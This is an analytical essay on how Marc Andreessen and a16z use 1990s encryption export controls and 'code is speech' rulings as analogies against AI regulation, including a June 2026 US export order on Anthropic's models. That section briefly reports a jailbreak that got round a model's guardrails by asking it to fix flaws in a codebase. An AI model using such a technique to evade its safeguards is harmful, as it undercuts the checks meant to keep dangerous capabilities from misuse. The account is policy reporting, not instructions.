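# Marc Andreessen's 1990s analogies in AI policy: encryption export controls, "code is speech" and light-touch internet regulation

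## What Andreessen and his firm take from the 1990s

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and investor who co-created the first widely used web browser and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. Since 2023, he and his partners have argued against government controls on artificial intelligence, especially limits on models that anyone can download. They rely heavily on the history of the 1990s. In that decade, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption and then largely backed down, federal judges in the Bernstein case treated computer code as speech, and the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for electronic commerce left the internet mainly to the private sector.

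Andreessen worked on the Mosaic browser as a student at the University of Illinois. He then co-founded Netscape, which sold its browser with full-strength encryption in the United States and weakened encryption abroad. AOL bought Netscape in 1999 for $4.2 billion, according to *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, his December 2024 interview with Bari Weiss in The Free Press. He and Horowitz started a16z in 2009, and by January 2025 the firm managed more than $40 billion, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

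The firm has invested a good deal of that money in AI. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) lists stakes in xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, and the blog Techdirt also counts a16z among OpenAI's investors. Andreessen also sits on Meta's board, as Fortune (2023) noted. He therefore stands to gain or lose from the rules he argues about, which is a good reason to check his account of the 1990s but doesn't show that it is wrong.

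His political work has grown alongside the investments. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump that summer and gave at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting him. By June 2026 he sat on PCAST, the president's council of outside advisers on science and technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS.

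### Keys, licences and weights

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and engineers measure its length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and a machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need roughly 10<sup>22</sup> years to try every 128-bit key.

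Export-grade encryption was deliberately weak. US companies shortened the key, typically to 40 bits, so that they could sell their software abroad. Strong encryption uses keys too long to find by trying them all, such as the 128-bit keys in Netscape's US version. A keynote published by Signal, the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app, describes the "crypto wars" as the legal and political fights of the 1990s over who could develop and deploy strong encryption, and whether it had to leave the government a way in. "Crypto" here is short for cryptography, not cryptocurrency.

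An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a product, or knowledge of it, reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. Under US rules, even showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as a "deemed export". The US has already applied such controls to AI. After a June 2026 order restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models, the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reported.

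A control on an AI model would mostly restrict a file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the system gives useful answers, and the finished weights determine what it does. Andreessen described a language model as a "giant matrix of numbers" in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them for anyone to download, run and modify. Published weights are called open weights, and the publisher cannot recall them once copies have spread. Andreessen's firm often says "open source" instead. That term comes from ordinary software, where it refers to instructions that a programmer can read, but nobody can read a matrix of weights in that way.

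### His statements, 2023 to 2026

Andreessen told the encryption story early on, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marc Andreessen* (2023), an interview published on 22 June. He recalled that Netscape had given ordinary people strong encryption at a time when exporting it was illegal. In fact, the law restricted only exports without a licence, and Americans were free to use strong encryption at home. He also said that banning open-source AI would require "draconian speech control". Encryption software and AI models are both files that people can copy and post, so a government that wants to stop their spread has to police what people send one another.

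He made the speech argument more directly a few weeks later, on an a16z-sponsored podcast that Fortune covered in July 2023. He said that a ban on open-source AI amounts to telling people that they cannot write code and post it. He also compared calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, in which sincere "Baptists" gave cover to "bootleggers" who expected to profit from the ban. In his comparison, the bootleggers are large AI companies that would welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

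By January 2024, when he spoke with Cowen, Andreessen had a general rule, "don't regulate the technology", and proposed regulating the use cases instead. He argued that the government had not regulated microchips, operating systems or databases as technologies, and that existing law already covers most uses of AI. A drug designed by AI, for example, needs the same approval from the Food and Drug Administration as any other. The firm now phrases this as "regulate use, not development". He also defended openness on security grounds. Programmers once hid their source code to keep attackers from finding its flaws, but learned over some decades that code is safer when it is published and many people check it. This lesson applies less easily to model weights than to source code, because outsiders can test a downloaded model but cannot find its flaws by reading it.

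Cowen also asked about President Biden's executive order on AI, and Andreessen said its best feature was that it "didn't overtly attempt to kill AI". He called its direct instructions "quite benign" and complained mainly that it had invited about fifteen agencies to claim authority over AI in undefined ways.

Andreessen met Biden officials in May 2024. That December he told Weiss that they had advised him not to fund AI startups, because the government meant to confine the technology to a few large companies under its close control. He said he objected that nobody can restrict mathematics that is already public. By his account, the officials replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and taken them out of the research community, and that it could do the same to the mathematics underneath AI. In a fuller telling that Mind Matters quotes, he and Horowitz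 asked how anyone could ban open-source AI when "it's just math and code on the internet".

The evidence for this exchange is one side's memory of a private meeting. TechCrunch observed that nobody knows how the others in the room recall it, and that Biden's public measures were milder. Masnick and Bode, who write Techdirt and sharply criticise Andreessen, quote a July 2024 podcast in which the two partners listed officials they had met: Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. The list does not show which of them, if any, talked about physics. All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration* reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's version. OpenAI would presumably have been one of the favoured companies. An official may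 well have said something of the kind, but it would be a mistake to treat the remark as the administration's policy, especially as Andreessen had called its main AI order benign four months before the meeting.

In March 2026 David Sacks, whom Trump had made his AI adviser, endorsed a resurfaced clip of the Weiss interview, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). His endorsement shows the story's influence in Washington but is not further evidence that the story is true.

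The supposed reply about physics also deserves an answer on its merits, because it is a rival analogy. Andreessen says that governments cannot restrict mathematics, citing encryption. But according to the Signal keynote, the US government had an effective monopoly on encryption for decades before the crypto wars and held back academic research on it. That control loosened only somewhat in the 1970s, so a government did restrict a branch of mathematics for a long time. The 1990s support the narrower and more useful claim that such a restriction became very hard to maintain once the knowledge was public and there was a large market for the products.

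Andreessen's later statements about the 1990s go beyond encryption. Talking to the Hoover Institution in January 2025, he described an unspoken "Deal" of the Clinton years, in which entrepreneurs built companies, got rich and gave the money away, and the government admired them and took their side in disputes abroad. He also gave Al Gore "tremendous credit" for sponsoring the law that funded the internet's backbone network and the national supercomputer centres, and said that these were "the preconditions for everything that followed", including his own work at Illinois.

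His partners rejected the nuclear comparison. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed how policymakers had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk. Horowitz went further in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), charging that Biden's team "played Manhattan Project" with closed models while Chinese developers won over the world's open-source users. The same page calls secrecy a delusion, on the grounds that American labs employ so many Chinese nationals. In a January 2026 discussion summarised by StationLM (2026), a16z partners cited encryption and cybersecurity as precedents for regulating the use of AI instead of its development.

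A month later Andreessen drew a commercial lesson from the same decade. In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026) he recalled how companies such as IBM and HP fought over proprietary versions of the Unix operating system until Linux, which was free and open, wiped out their profits like "an asteroid strike". He said open-source AI might do the same, and that the world gained from Linux. He added that Chinese companies have so far reproduced in open form whatever the big American labs achieve. The Linux comparison is a forecast about markets and does not by itself show what a government should permit. The remark about Chinese companies matters more for policy because it is a claim about foreign availability, and a control is futile when buyers can get an equivalent product from another country.

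In June 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) again drew on the early commercial internet, this time to argue that common fears about technology rest on a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. In a satirical post the same month, reported by Coinlive, Andreessen suggested that today's AI regulators would once have banned horse-drawn carriages.

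### Three arguments and how to test them

Andreessen rarely explains his reasoning step by step. The three arguments below reconstruct it from these statements, each in the strongest form his words allow.

| Analogy | Premise about the 1990s | Claimed likeness to AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners, and hurt US companies and their customers | Model weights are also mathematics in a file that crosses borders at almost no cost, and foreign labs publish good ones | Export controls and limits on open weights will fail, and foreign competitors will gain |
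| "Code is speech" | Courts held that the First Amendment protects the publication of encryption code | People also write AI code and publish models as files | A ban on publishing open weights is unconstitutional censorship |
| Light-touch internet regulation | The government made few rules for the internet in advance, and a world-leading US industry grew up | AI is likewise a young technology with many uses, most of which existing law covers | Government should regulate use, not development |

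The Clinton administration is both a bad example and a good one in this table. It kept export controls on encryption for most of its time in office, and during the same years it wrote the policy that a16z now holds up as a model. It is consistent to praise one policy and condemn the other, but because the 1990s had no single approach, anyone who appeals to the decade has to say which part of it applies to AI, and why.

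Each argument depends on the accuracy of a claim about the past, and some of the evidence is good. A *Prepared Statement* to Congress from the 1990s named companies in Britain, Germany and Japan that were already selling strong encryption worldwide while US exporters worked under a 56-bit limit. But the statement came from an opponent of the rules, and foreign sales don't prove that the controls achieved nothing. The controls may have slowed the spread of strong encryption for some years, which may have been all officials wanted.

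For the analogy to hold, AI must resemble encryption in whatever caused the export controls to fail. Calling both "math" does not establish that, since the design of a nuclear weapon is also mathematics on paper. If controls on encryption failed because competent programmers anywhere could write the software from published methods on ordinary computers, the analogy depends on how easily a foreign lab can build an equivalent model. Andreessen's word also covers both the equations behind language models and the weights of particular models. The equations are public, and no government could withdraw them now, but a model's weights may exist only on one company's servers, where a control could still have some effect.

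A difference between two cases weakens an analogy if it would have changed the original decision. Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, though it also hides criminals from the police. People who want limits on open weights worry that models could help users attack others. If that danger is serious enough, a control that delays access by a year might be justified even if some people evade it, although a similarly porous control on browsers was not. If the danger is slight, the 1990s precedent is stronger.

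The 1990s precedents support conclusions only about similar cases. The failure of export licensing for encryption is weak evidence about a duty to test a model before release, which is closer to what SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required of developers. A ruling about source code that a mathematician wrote to explain his ideas may or may not cover model weights, which are numbers produced by a machine.

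The nuclear comparison that Andreessen attributes to the Biden officials has to pass the same tests, and it has its own problems. Secrecy about nuclear physics worked as well as it did partly because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, scarce materials that governments could guard. The nearest counterpart for training a large model is the supply of advanced chips, but running the model takes far fewer chips once someone has published its weights.

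## Weakened encryption at Netscape and the case against AI export controls

The US government put encryption on its Munitions List in November 1954, when almost all the buyers were armed forces. It was still on the list forty years later, when Netscape released its first browser. Exporting anything on the list required a State Department license, so a company selling strong encryption abroad needed the same kind of permission as an arms maker. The one quick route was a 1992 agreement between a software trade association and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the US government. It allowed products using two particular ciphers to be exported after a short review if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

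Netscape therefore made two editions of its browser. In both, the browser and the website first used a long public key to agree on a secret, then encrypted the traffic with a shorter secret key. The US edition used public keys of at least 1,024 bits and secret keys of 128 bits, while the international edition used 512-bit public keys and 40-bit secret keys. Public keys have to be longer because an attacker breaks them by factoring a number, which is much faster than trying every possible key.

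At a million keys a second, it takes about 12.7 days to try all 2<sup>40</sup> secret keys of the international edition and about 10<sup>25</sup> years to try all 2<sup>128</sup> keys of the US edition.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, showed that the first figure was within practical reach. A member of the cypherpunks, a mailing list of privacy-minded programmers, had posted a recorded Netscape session as a challenge. Doligez ran his search on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at INRIA and two other French institutions, and found the key in eight days. On average a search finds the key halfway through, so eight days is consistent with a rate a little below a million keys a second. Netscape replied that he had decrypted a single session, using computer time worth roughly $10,000, and that the 128-bit edition remained far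 out of reach.

Americans were free to use the US edition, but getting it took enough extra steps that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international one. The export rule therefore weakened Americans' encryption too, although it was aimed only at foreigners. This helps Andreessen's case, but his later recollection leaves it out.

### How the controls ended

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. The new rules let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key, by the end of 1998. Banks got better terms from 1997, when the international version of a browser could switch to 128-bit encryption while connected to an approved bank's server. Customers abroad could therefore have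 strong encryption for banking but not for email.

The 56-bit limit did not last either. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Soon afterwards, the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a one-time review. Exporters of publicly available source code only had to notify the government.

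Netscape's leaders did not always oppose government access as firmly as the later story suggests. In late 1995 Jim Clark, who had founded the company with Andreessen, angered privacy campaigners with remarks that seemed to accept key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of encryption keys that the government can obtain. Netscape then said it opposed compulsory escrow, and its chief executive, Jim Barksdale, argued in Congress for looser export rules.

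Leaked software was not enough to end the export controls, which lasted almost nine years after PGP, Phil Zimmermann's free program for encrypting email, reached the internet in 1991. During those years, online shopping made encryption, once a specialist's tool, a necessity for retailers. Software companies believed that bad publicity about weak keys was hurting sales, the Bernstein litigation put the rules at legal risk, and by 1999 more than half the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to remove most of them. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau, who together wrote a standard history of the subject, describe the January 2000 rules as the product of a long tug of war between the computer industry and the government that the industry thought it had won.

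The controls did achieve something for the government. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, judged that they had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It recommended relaxing them gradually rather than abolishing them. What the NSA read in those years because of 40-bit keys is secret, so outsiders cannot properly judge how much the government gained.

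Some of the harm from the export rules appeared fifteen years after they ended. In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced a flaw they called FREAK. Many web servers still supported the old 512-bit export keys because nobody had removed them, and an attacker between a browser and such a server could trick the two into using one. By then anyone could factor a 512-bit key within hours on rented computers for about $100. The flaw affected Apple's and Google's phone browsers, and the researchers demonstrated it on the NSA's website. It put Americans at risk too, although the export rules had never limited the encryption they could use.

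### From browsers to model weights

Andreessen and his partners' argument against AI controls closely follows this history. They argue that software spreads regardless of the law, foreign competitors take the market, and people at home end up less secure.

On the first point, encryption and model weights spread in different ways. The methods for strong encryption were in journals and textbooks, so one or two capable programmers abroad could implement them on ordinary computers. In the mid-1990s an Australian, Eric Young, wrote a free version of Netscape's whole security protocol. Another free program from Australia, Fortify, restored full-length keys to the international edition of Netscape's browser.

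Nobody can rebuild a leading AI model that way. A foreign lab can learn how to train one from the published equations, but it still needs the data, many advanced chips and the money to run them. Once a lab publishes its weights, however, they spread as easily as PGP did, and nobody abroad needs to repeat the training. The encryption precedent is therefore much better evidence about weights already in circulation than about weights that have never left a company's servers.

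By the end of the 1990s, encryption was almost fully available from foreign suppliers. In June 1999, a survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. A properly written Swiss or Israeli product gave the same protection as an American one because it used the same algorithm. In AI, a narrow gap remains. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap for open models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

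A few months could help a good deal in cybersecurity, because the owners of important software could use the strongest model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything like it. But they would be of little help to an official who wants to keep a capability out of China permanently.

Raschka's figures also support a strong argument for a16z's position. He put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models and three months behind Kimi. An export control that covered only American open models of that standard would deprive foreigners of almost nothing, since they could download a better one from China. The argument is weaker if an American company wants to publish the weights of a model better than any foreign one.

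Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), two members of a16z's policy staff, make the claim about lost markets in detail in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They report that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones, that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026. The 30% figure comes from a16z's own study with OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models and whose customers may not be typical.

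Even if the figures are right, export controls can't have caused the Chinese lead, because the United States had none on open weights. Ramaswamy and Perault note that the Commerce Department left open weights out of its AI export rule at the end of the Biden administration because it judged that the economic and social benefits outweighed the risks at the time. They blame the "shadow" that proposals for licensing and bans cast over American developers after 2022. That may have deterred some companies, but Chinese firms also had their own reasons to give models away, and the paper does not separate the two effects. Netscape, by contrast, was forced by export controls to ship a worse product than its foreign competitors could sell.

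The claim about security at home applies least well to AI. Unlike encryption, an AI model that finds flaws in software is as useful for breaking in as for repairing the flaws. If a government withholds such a model, both attackers and defenders lose a tool, and which of them loses more is a factual question that can't be settled by looking at the browser wars. The United States ran a short, unplanned experiment on this question in June 2026.

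### The June 2026 order

Early that month Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Mythos 5, which is particularly good at finding security flaws, went only to organisations the company had vetted. The public got Fable 5, which had guardrails that passed risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. It told the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch both models off for all customers, because it had no way of checking which of them were foreign nationals. Its other models stayed available.

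The letter did not explain the security concern, but the cause was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's guardrails. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

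The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official saying much the same. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026), a blog's collection of reports on the affair, includes one outside opinion, from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She read the report on the flaw at Anthropic's request and thought the danger was greatly overstated.

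After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department partly relented in a letter of 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. The partners were more than a hundred agencies and companies, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the government had forced Fable offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers could use Fable again the next day.

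The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments and trained a new filter to catch the reported technique. The company maintained that the technique had only produced routine defensive work. For a time, the filter also sent some ordinary coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8. Like the users of Netscape's international edition, Fable's customers got a somewhat weaker product so that the company could satisfy the US government.

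### What the 1990s comparison missed

Several people cited the encryption story at once. In *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus recalled that activists had printed PGP's source code as a book because the law protected books but treated floppy disks as arms exports. A T-shirt with three lines of encryption code legally counted as a munition. He wrote that the controls collapsed "because math does not stop at customs".

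That is a fair description of PGP but not of Fable. Once a copy of an encryption program left the country, nobody could recall it. Fable's users never had a copy of the model. They sent requests to Anthropic's computers and received text in return, while the weights stayed on those computers. Without a copy, users could not get around the government's order by printing the model on a T-shirt. The order had to reach only one company to take both models offline.

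The order most closely resembles the 1990s controls in its effect on Americans. In the 1990s, Americans ended up with browsers that had weak encryption because proving their location was too much trouble. In 2026, they lost access to Fable because they had no way to prove their citizenship. The NSA, which had been finding the models useful, also lost access, as Masnick (2026) pointed out on the blog Techdirt. A company that had already verified its customers' nationality could comply without shutting everyone out, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider such checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

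Rivals can copy some of even a hosted model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers, a practice known as distillation. A control on foreign access would make this harder, but it would not stop foreign labs from improving by other means. During the shutdown, the Chinese security firm 360 announced a tool that it said could match Mythos, though this was a seller's claim about its own product. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted by mjtsai, thought the order would not help because the problem was the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model.

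Some critics of the order wanted to improve the controls rather than abolish them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called targeted limits on access to models "prudent", but he objected to a ban on all countries at once, without warning, from a department that was allowing powerful chips to go to China. His complaint shows a weakness in the encryption analogy, since anyone could run PGP on a home computer and the government of the 1990s had no scarce chips to withhold.

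Andreessen's own reaction was unclear. Dean W. Ball, who had earlier worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, publicly asked him whether he supported "export controls on neural network parameters or not". In posts reproduced by thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Ball then complained that Andreessen had treated a modest reporting requirement under Biden as a mortal threat to American AI but called worldwide controls "based", internet slang for admirable, when they hurt a company he disliked. Because the word comes from an angry opponent's paraphrase, it is weak evidence of what Andreessen meant. Ball's account of the earlier period is also too simple, because Andreessen had called the direct instructions in Biden's order benign. Andreessen's satirical post of June 2026 doesn't clarify his position, since it exaggerated both sides and, according to Coinlive, reached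 no single conclusion.

Techdirt made the political charge most bluntly in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), which argued that investors had backed Trump partly out of fear of a mild Biden order, and that some of them were now cheering a president who had taken models off the market, while others kept quiet. Two weeks later Masnick wrote that there were only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz. That was not quite right about Andreessen, as the exchange with Ball shows, but the main charge is correct. The administration he had supported imposed a far more drastic control on AI models than anything Biden had ordered, and it restricted the technology itself, which by his own rule a government should leave alone. Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of AI regulation, called the action "truly outrageous" even though he thought Anthropic had invited it.

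None of this makes the encryption argument wrong. An argument can be sound when the person who makes it applies it unevenly.

### The exemption for open source

The order did not affect open weights, which a16z most wants to protect. In April 2026, two months before the order, Ramaswamy and Perault had asked the government to keep exempting open-source tools from export restrictions and to apply those exemptions to AI. They reason that the developer of an open tool cannot control what people abroad do with it. If so, a licensing rule that held developers responsible for foreign users would amount to a ban on publishing.

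The January 2000 rule on public source code is a precedent for the request, but it was written for programs whose equivalents were already on sale in dozens of countries. Licensing would be unworkable because a developer cannot control a tool after publishing it. That lack of control does not show that publication is safe, and someone who fears a particular model would cite it as a reason to stop the release.

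The Commerce Department gave a better reason for the exemption when it left open weights out of its rule. It compared benefits and risks, which officials can do again as models change. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the department, likewise recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. It looked at marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed ones. By that test, an American model that merely equals Kimi should be exempt from export controls. For a model that could do what Mythos 5 does, with guardrails that any user could remove, officials would need to make a fresh assessment and could not rely on the history of the 40-bit browser.

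## Whether "code is speech" protects model weights

The export rules that made Netscape ship a browser with weak encryption also applied to people who weren't selling anything, such as Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to show that it was absurd for the rules to control encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a file into a short string that nobody can turn back into the file. Snuffle could turn any good hash function into an encryption system. The program filled fewer than four printed pages and didn't include a hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything on its own.

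Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle as a paper, as a C program, or as instructions in English. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper but not over the program or the instructions.

Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code, the text a programmer writes, is speech under the First Amendment. In December she held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The government had just moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and in August 1997 she struck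 down that department's rules as well.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with her. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection just because a computer can run it. They ruled against the licensing system because it covered scientific writing and let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security and foreign policy. Officials also had no firm deadline for a decision, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

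Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the opinion, stressed its limits. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote, and she left open whether the ruling covered object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. That question matters for AI because a file of weights looks more like object code than like source code. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought that even source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He would have let Bernstein argue only that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work.

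The opinion stood for less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. They never held the rehearing, because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in October 2002 a Justice Department lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, and said officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

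The most quoted judgment in the "code is speech" tradition therefore does not bind any court. Patel's rulings do not bind other courts either, because they are district court decisions. Other judges may still find the reasoning in both persuasive. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on the law professor Michael Froomkin's blog, concluded that *Junger v. Daley* was now the leading precedent on cryptography.

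### What protection means in practice

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted needed a licence. It allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook but said that an electronic copy containing the same kind of code might need one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

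That did not settle whether the export rules were lawful, because the government may restrict protected speech if it has good enough reasons. If a law targets what someone says, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. If a law restricts speech only incidentally, they apply intermediate scrutiny, and the law survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens no more speech than needed. The Supreme Court set out this second test in 1968, when it upheld the conviction of a protester who had burned his draft card.

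Under the intermediate standard the Sixth Circuit discussed, the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would actually reduce them. Because the encryption rules had just changed, the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether they met that standard.

An earlier case shows how lenient the same test can be. In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department let him export the book but not a diskette of the same code. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that the code was speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the restriction. The government had imposed it to keep foreign intelligence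 targets from hiding their messages, not to suppress the ideas the code expressed.

Karn objected that foreigners could already get the software elsewhere, the same foreign availability argument a16z now makes about Chinese models. Richey refused to weigh it because he considered it a foreign policy question for the president. Foreign availability would matter under the *Junger* standard, since a rule that foreigners can avoid by downloading an equivalent file may not reduce any harm. Richey's view carries limited weight as precedent because an appeals court sent the case back to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 1997 after the rules had changed.

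*Universal City Studios v. Corley* ended in a final ruling on whether code is speech. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVD films. Hollywood studios sued him under a 1998 law against distributing tools that break copy protection. In November 2001 the federal appeals court in New York held that computer code can be speech, and added that experienced programmers can read even object code. But it upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it.

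The judges reasoned that the law targeted what DeCSS did, not what a programmer might learn from reading it. They compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys, which would still be valid if some of the keys had slogans on them. Unlike a recipe, which does nothing until a cook reads and follows it, a program can act at the click of a mouse. The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

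*Corley* is an awkward precedent for a16z in two ways. The court upheld the order even though DeCSS was already widely available online. It also accepted that Congress could have punished only the people who used such a program to access films unlawfully, but held that the Constitution did not require that limit. Regulating use instead of development may still be the wiser policy, but under this reasoning the First Amendment does not require it.

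### Files for printing guns

The newest important ruling on code concerns 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol without a serial number. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, recounts that in 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop, and the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun maker. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law.

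In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against the plaintiffs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges agreed that code can be protected speech but found that the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts to show that these files were expressive. The Second Amendment Foundation complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the case had largely turned on technicalities. That description is partisan, but the ruling did not declare every gun file unprotected.

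The court refused a rehearing in April, and in August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code that shows further signs of expression. They say the Third Circuit has split from other appeals courts, which waited to consider what code does until they weighed the government's reasons for restricting it.

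Under the approach in *Corley*, an AI developer that showed its file conveyed some information would at least make the government justify a ban. The developer would face an earlier hurdle under the Third Circuit's approach. It would first have to explain in detail what its weights express, and might lose before a judge considered the government's reasons.

### SB 1047 and the campaign against it

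The speech argument became a political issue in 2024 through SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. After amendments, it mainly covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In the version the Senate passed in May, a developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extreme capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. Otherwise it had to take precautions against such uses, which are hard to keep in place once the weights are public. The bill would therefore have stopped developers from openly releasing a dangerous model, but not one they could certify as safe.

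Andreessen's firm led the opposition. *Lies and deception*, an article the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote that summer, reports that the firm hired a close adviser of Governor Gavin Newsom as a lobbyist and urged voters to lobby against the bill. The article also accuses the firm of outright lies. Some of the firm's claims were false, but others were arguable.

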